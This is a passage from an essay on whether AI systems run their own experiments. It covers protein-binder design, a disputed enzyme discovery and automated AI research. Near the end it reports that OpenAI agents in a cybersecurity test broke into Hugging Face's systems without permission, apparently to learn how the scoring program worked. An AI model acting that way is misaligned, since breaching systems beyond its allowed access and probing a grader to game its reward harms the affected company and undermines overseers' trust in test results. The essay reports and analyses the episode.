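Anthropic's staff chose the targets and gave two Claude models detailed instructions, scientific papers and protein-design programs. Claude decided where on each target the proteins should attach, ran the programs, and selected 30 designs for each target in each run. Staff approved requests, such as for network access, but gave no scientific guidance once the work had begun. They then had two outside companies make and test the designs.

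Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27 per cent) attached to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic gives as typical for the field. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets but failed with all 90 designs against maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface offers little to hold on to. Most of the targets are well-studied benchmarks, but Anthropic included two from recent competitions so that Claude could not rely on published successes.

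One Claude model, Mythos Preview, succeeded with 26.7 per cent of its designs when it worked on all its targets in one session and 35.1 per cent when it worked on each target in a separate session. Concentrating on one target may have helped, but the separate sessions also allowed more computing time per target. Each had up to 2,500 processor-hours, whereas the combined session had 12,500 for all its targets.

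Claude finished its designs before the companies tested any of them. It refined them using computer models of how proteins fold and attach, but it could not use the laboratory results to revise them. Adam, in contrast, repeatedly tested and revised its guesses, although choosing a strain of yeast is much easier than designing a protein.

### A new enzyme system, and a dispute about it

Anthropic's best-known claim of a discovery, the enzyme system it announced in September 2026, began with old data. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, staff asked Claude to find unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, about 950 Claude agents found more than 200,000 of them, picked some 3,500 candidate systems for a closer look and narrowed these to 20.

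One agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, measured their spacing, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic's scientists then took over the investigation. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the row produces separate short pieces of RNA while the virus that carries it infects a bacterium. This suggests that the repeats have a function, though nobody knows what it is.

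Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says that its scientists gave only high-level direction. That fairly describes the search, but the search did not alter any living thing, and people did all the laboratory work that followed. Claude read the records much as Ledger would in the imaginary laboratory, except that it also chose where to look next.

The finding was also less new than the headlines suggested. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that biologists had described an enzyme of this kind and the neighbouring DNA in 2021. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and a second, unexplained gene. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* cites Amodei as saying that a Stanford team had independently described a similar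 but distinct system.

A University of Copenhagen biologist named Mestre raised a more serious challenge. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. The team had studied the enzyme system for four years without publishing its results. It had used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three years, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*. Mestre asked whether Claude had reasoned its way to the result or had partly drawn on the team's information.

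Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists had no access to such records. The first point doesn't answer Mestre, because his team hadn't published. The other two do, but outsiders can't verify them.

The record of the agents' work gives Anthropic some support. Yoon and colleagues say it shows Claude examining the DNA directly and remarking on the unusual repeats. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent saw the pattern in the data it was given, but training could still have influenced which patterns it chose to pursue. A useful check would be to ask the same model, without the database, for details that only the Copenhagen team knew. If it could supply them, Mestre's suspicion would be hard to dismiss.

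Neither side has established who understood the system first. But if Mestre is right about the earlier work, people found the same thing without 950 agents, and the agents' advantage would be mostly speed.

The table shows how people and machines divided the work in the physical and human studies.

| Case | Who designed the test | Who approved it | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam, from a fixed set of strains and nutrients | Nobody, test by test | A robot, with technicians supplying it |
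| Coscientist | GPT-4, from published procedures | Nobody, step by step | A robot, with people moving the plates |
| Protein recipes | GPT-5 | Software that checked each recipe | Ginkgo's robots |
| Psychology studies | AI agents, from established measures | Nobody at each stage, in autonomous mode | AI agents and an online platform |
| Minibinders | Claude, with specialised programs | Staff, by placing the order | Outside companies |
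| Enzyme system | Claude chose the candidate to test | Anthropic's scientists | Anthropic's scientists |

The last row may soon change. Business Standard reports that Anthropic wants Claude to direct laboratory robots with limited human help, though the company's head of life sciences says this is still in its "very early innings".

### When the experiment is a program

AI research seems to suit an AI experimenter better than biology does, because many AI experiments are programs. A system can change one line, run the program again with everything else the same, and compare the results. This isolates the effect of the change almost perfectly, and it requires no biological samples or laboratory robots.

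The AI Scientist, which appeared in 2024, was an early attempt to automate the whole research process. It generated ideas about machine learning, wrote and ran the code, drafted a paper and had another program review it. Wehr and colleagues note that a paper from this line of work later passed peer review for a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. King thinks the system's findings remained incremental and depended heavily on the starting code people had given it.

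Newer models still had trouble when experts judged the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and people may be strict with rival answers to their own questions. Still, the agents ran the experiments themselves, so an inability to run them doesn't explain the rejections.

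Developers give more favourable figures for their own research. A headline in Business Today gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The estimate is for August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The increase may well be real, but outsiders can't check it. Claude's share of the work can also rise faster than its share of the discoveries if it takes over many routine tests of small changes while people still have most of the ideas that matter.

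### Choosing from a menu

King argues that all these systems can only choose among kinds of experiment that people have already defined. Adam chose among growth tests, and many automated laboratories choose temperatures or concentrations within a set range. King distinguishes this from inventing an experiment, which means starting with a hypothesis, the available materials and a description of the laboratory, and devising a procedure whose result would count for or against the hypothesis.

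To test a hypothesis, the system has to work out what would look different if the hypothesis were false, find a way to make that difference visible, and plan actions that don't accidentally introduce another difference. To tell nickel's effect from copper's, Bench only has to leave one salt out. If the two metals were available only in a single compound, Bench would need a new way to remove one metal or observe each one's effect separately, and no choice of temperature would help.

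The laboratory cases mostly fit King's description. GPT-5 chose recipes for a measurement that people had selected, and the psychology system used measures that psychologists had tested for years. Coscientist turned known procedures into code. In each case, the most original contribution was a new combination or a new hypothesis.

The enzyme search is a partial exception. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary search programs sort what they find by features that people specify in advance, so they can miss anything else. Claude noticed a row of repeats that no one had told it to look for, and research often begins with that kind of observation. But Claude only noticed a pattern in a database. It didn't invent a way to measure or change something, and people used standard laboratory methods to follow up the finding.

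The minibinders are harder to classify. Each successful one is a new molecule, and a molecule that blocks a protein gives biologists a new way to intervene on it. Some of Claude's designs attach to TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, in humans, monkeys and mice. The attachment tests didn't show whether these designs also block TNFα, but if they do, researchers could use the same molecule to suppress it in all three species. In that sense, an AI system can already produce new means of intervention, but Claude didn't think of making binders, and it used design programs that people had written for the purpose.

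King's limit is weaker in software, where a system that can write any program can choose from a very large range of experiments. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed to satisfy the experts, so more freedom in choosing experiments apparently isn't enough to produce good research.

King's standard is also high, since his examples of new experimental technology include the microscope, the particle accelerator and the DNA sequencer. Most human scientists never invent anything comparable. They adapt methods learned from others, and many make important discoveries that way. The limit is therefore a good reason to deny that present systems do everything science requires, but not that they experiment.

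Engineers also deliberately limit the actions these systems can choose, because a wrong command to a laboratory can destroy equipment or hurt someone. King thinks it unsafe to turn a language model's prose into robot commands without checking them against the equipment and the safety rules. A system allowed only to select temperatures will never propose a new instrument, even if it could design one. The record is therefore better evidence of what people have allowed these systems to do than of what they could do without those limits.

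### Asked and unasked

People requested nearly every experiment described here. They told Adam to study yeast, GPT-5 to lower the cost of a protein, and Claude to make binders, and they supplied the equipment. Stronger models have produced better designs and made fewer errors, but these cases don't show that stronger models are more inclined to experiment. GPT-4 ran reactions in 2023 because chemists had connected it to a robot. Claude was far more capable in 2026, but people did the laboratory work on the enzyme because Anthropic had arranged it that way.

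In one modest example, Claude Opus 5 went further than its instructions. Anthropic gave it raw data from a machine that detects the hydrogen atoms in a compound and briefly asked it to process the data and pick out the peaks. Claude identified four broad peaks that probably came from hydrogen attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It then proposed adding heavy water, which replaces such hydrogen atoms and makes their peaks shrink or disappear. The laboratory had independently run the same test three days after the first measurement.

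Claude seems to have been asked only for analysis, so it proposed the check unprompted. The check was a standard one that any chemistry textbook might suggest, and Claude did not try to run it. When it received the results, it first reported that all four peaks had vanished, then checked its work and found that only two had. Compass behaves this way, and a system could do so without caring whether anyone took its advice.

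A more troubling case occurred outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

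This was closer to a break-in than to an experiment, but the agents were trying to learn something. They had tools and a goal, and they acted without permission. An agent that seeks reward has an obvious reason to do this, since knowing how the scoring works can help it score well. The episode is therefore evidence that capable agents will gather information on their own initiative when it serves their task. It is weaker evidence that they value knowledge for its own sake, because nothing suggests that these agents would have cared about the scoring program if they had not been taking the test.

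AI systems don't always run useful experiments, even when they have the tools and permission to. The models that explored AutumnBench's small worlds, for example, could restart without penalty but rarely did. Later models may explore better.

To find out whether greater intelligence itself leads to experimenting, researchers would have to give different models the same opportunities. They could give weaker and stronger models the old records about nickel and copper, access to the laboratory robot, and a request for the best answer, without mentioning tests. A test could change the answer in only some versions of the task. If stronger models booked the robot more often, and mainly in those versions, their greater ability would be making them experiment. If they booked it only after someone suggested a test, the suggestion would be the main cause.
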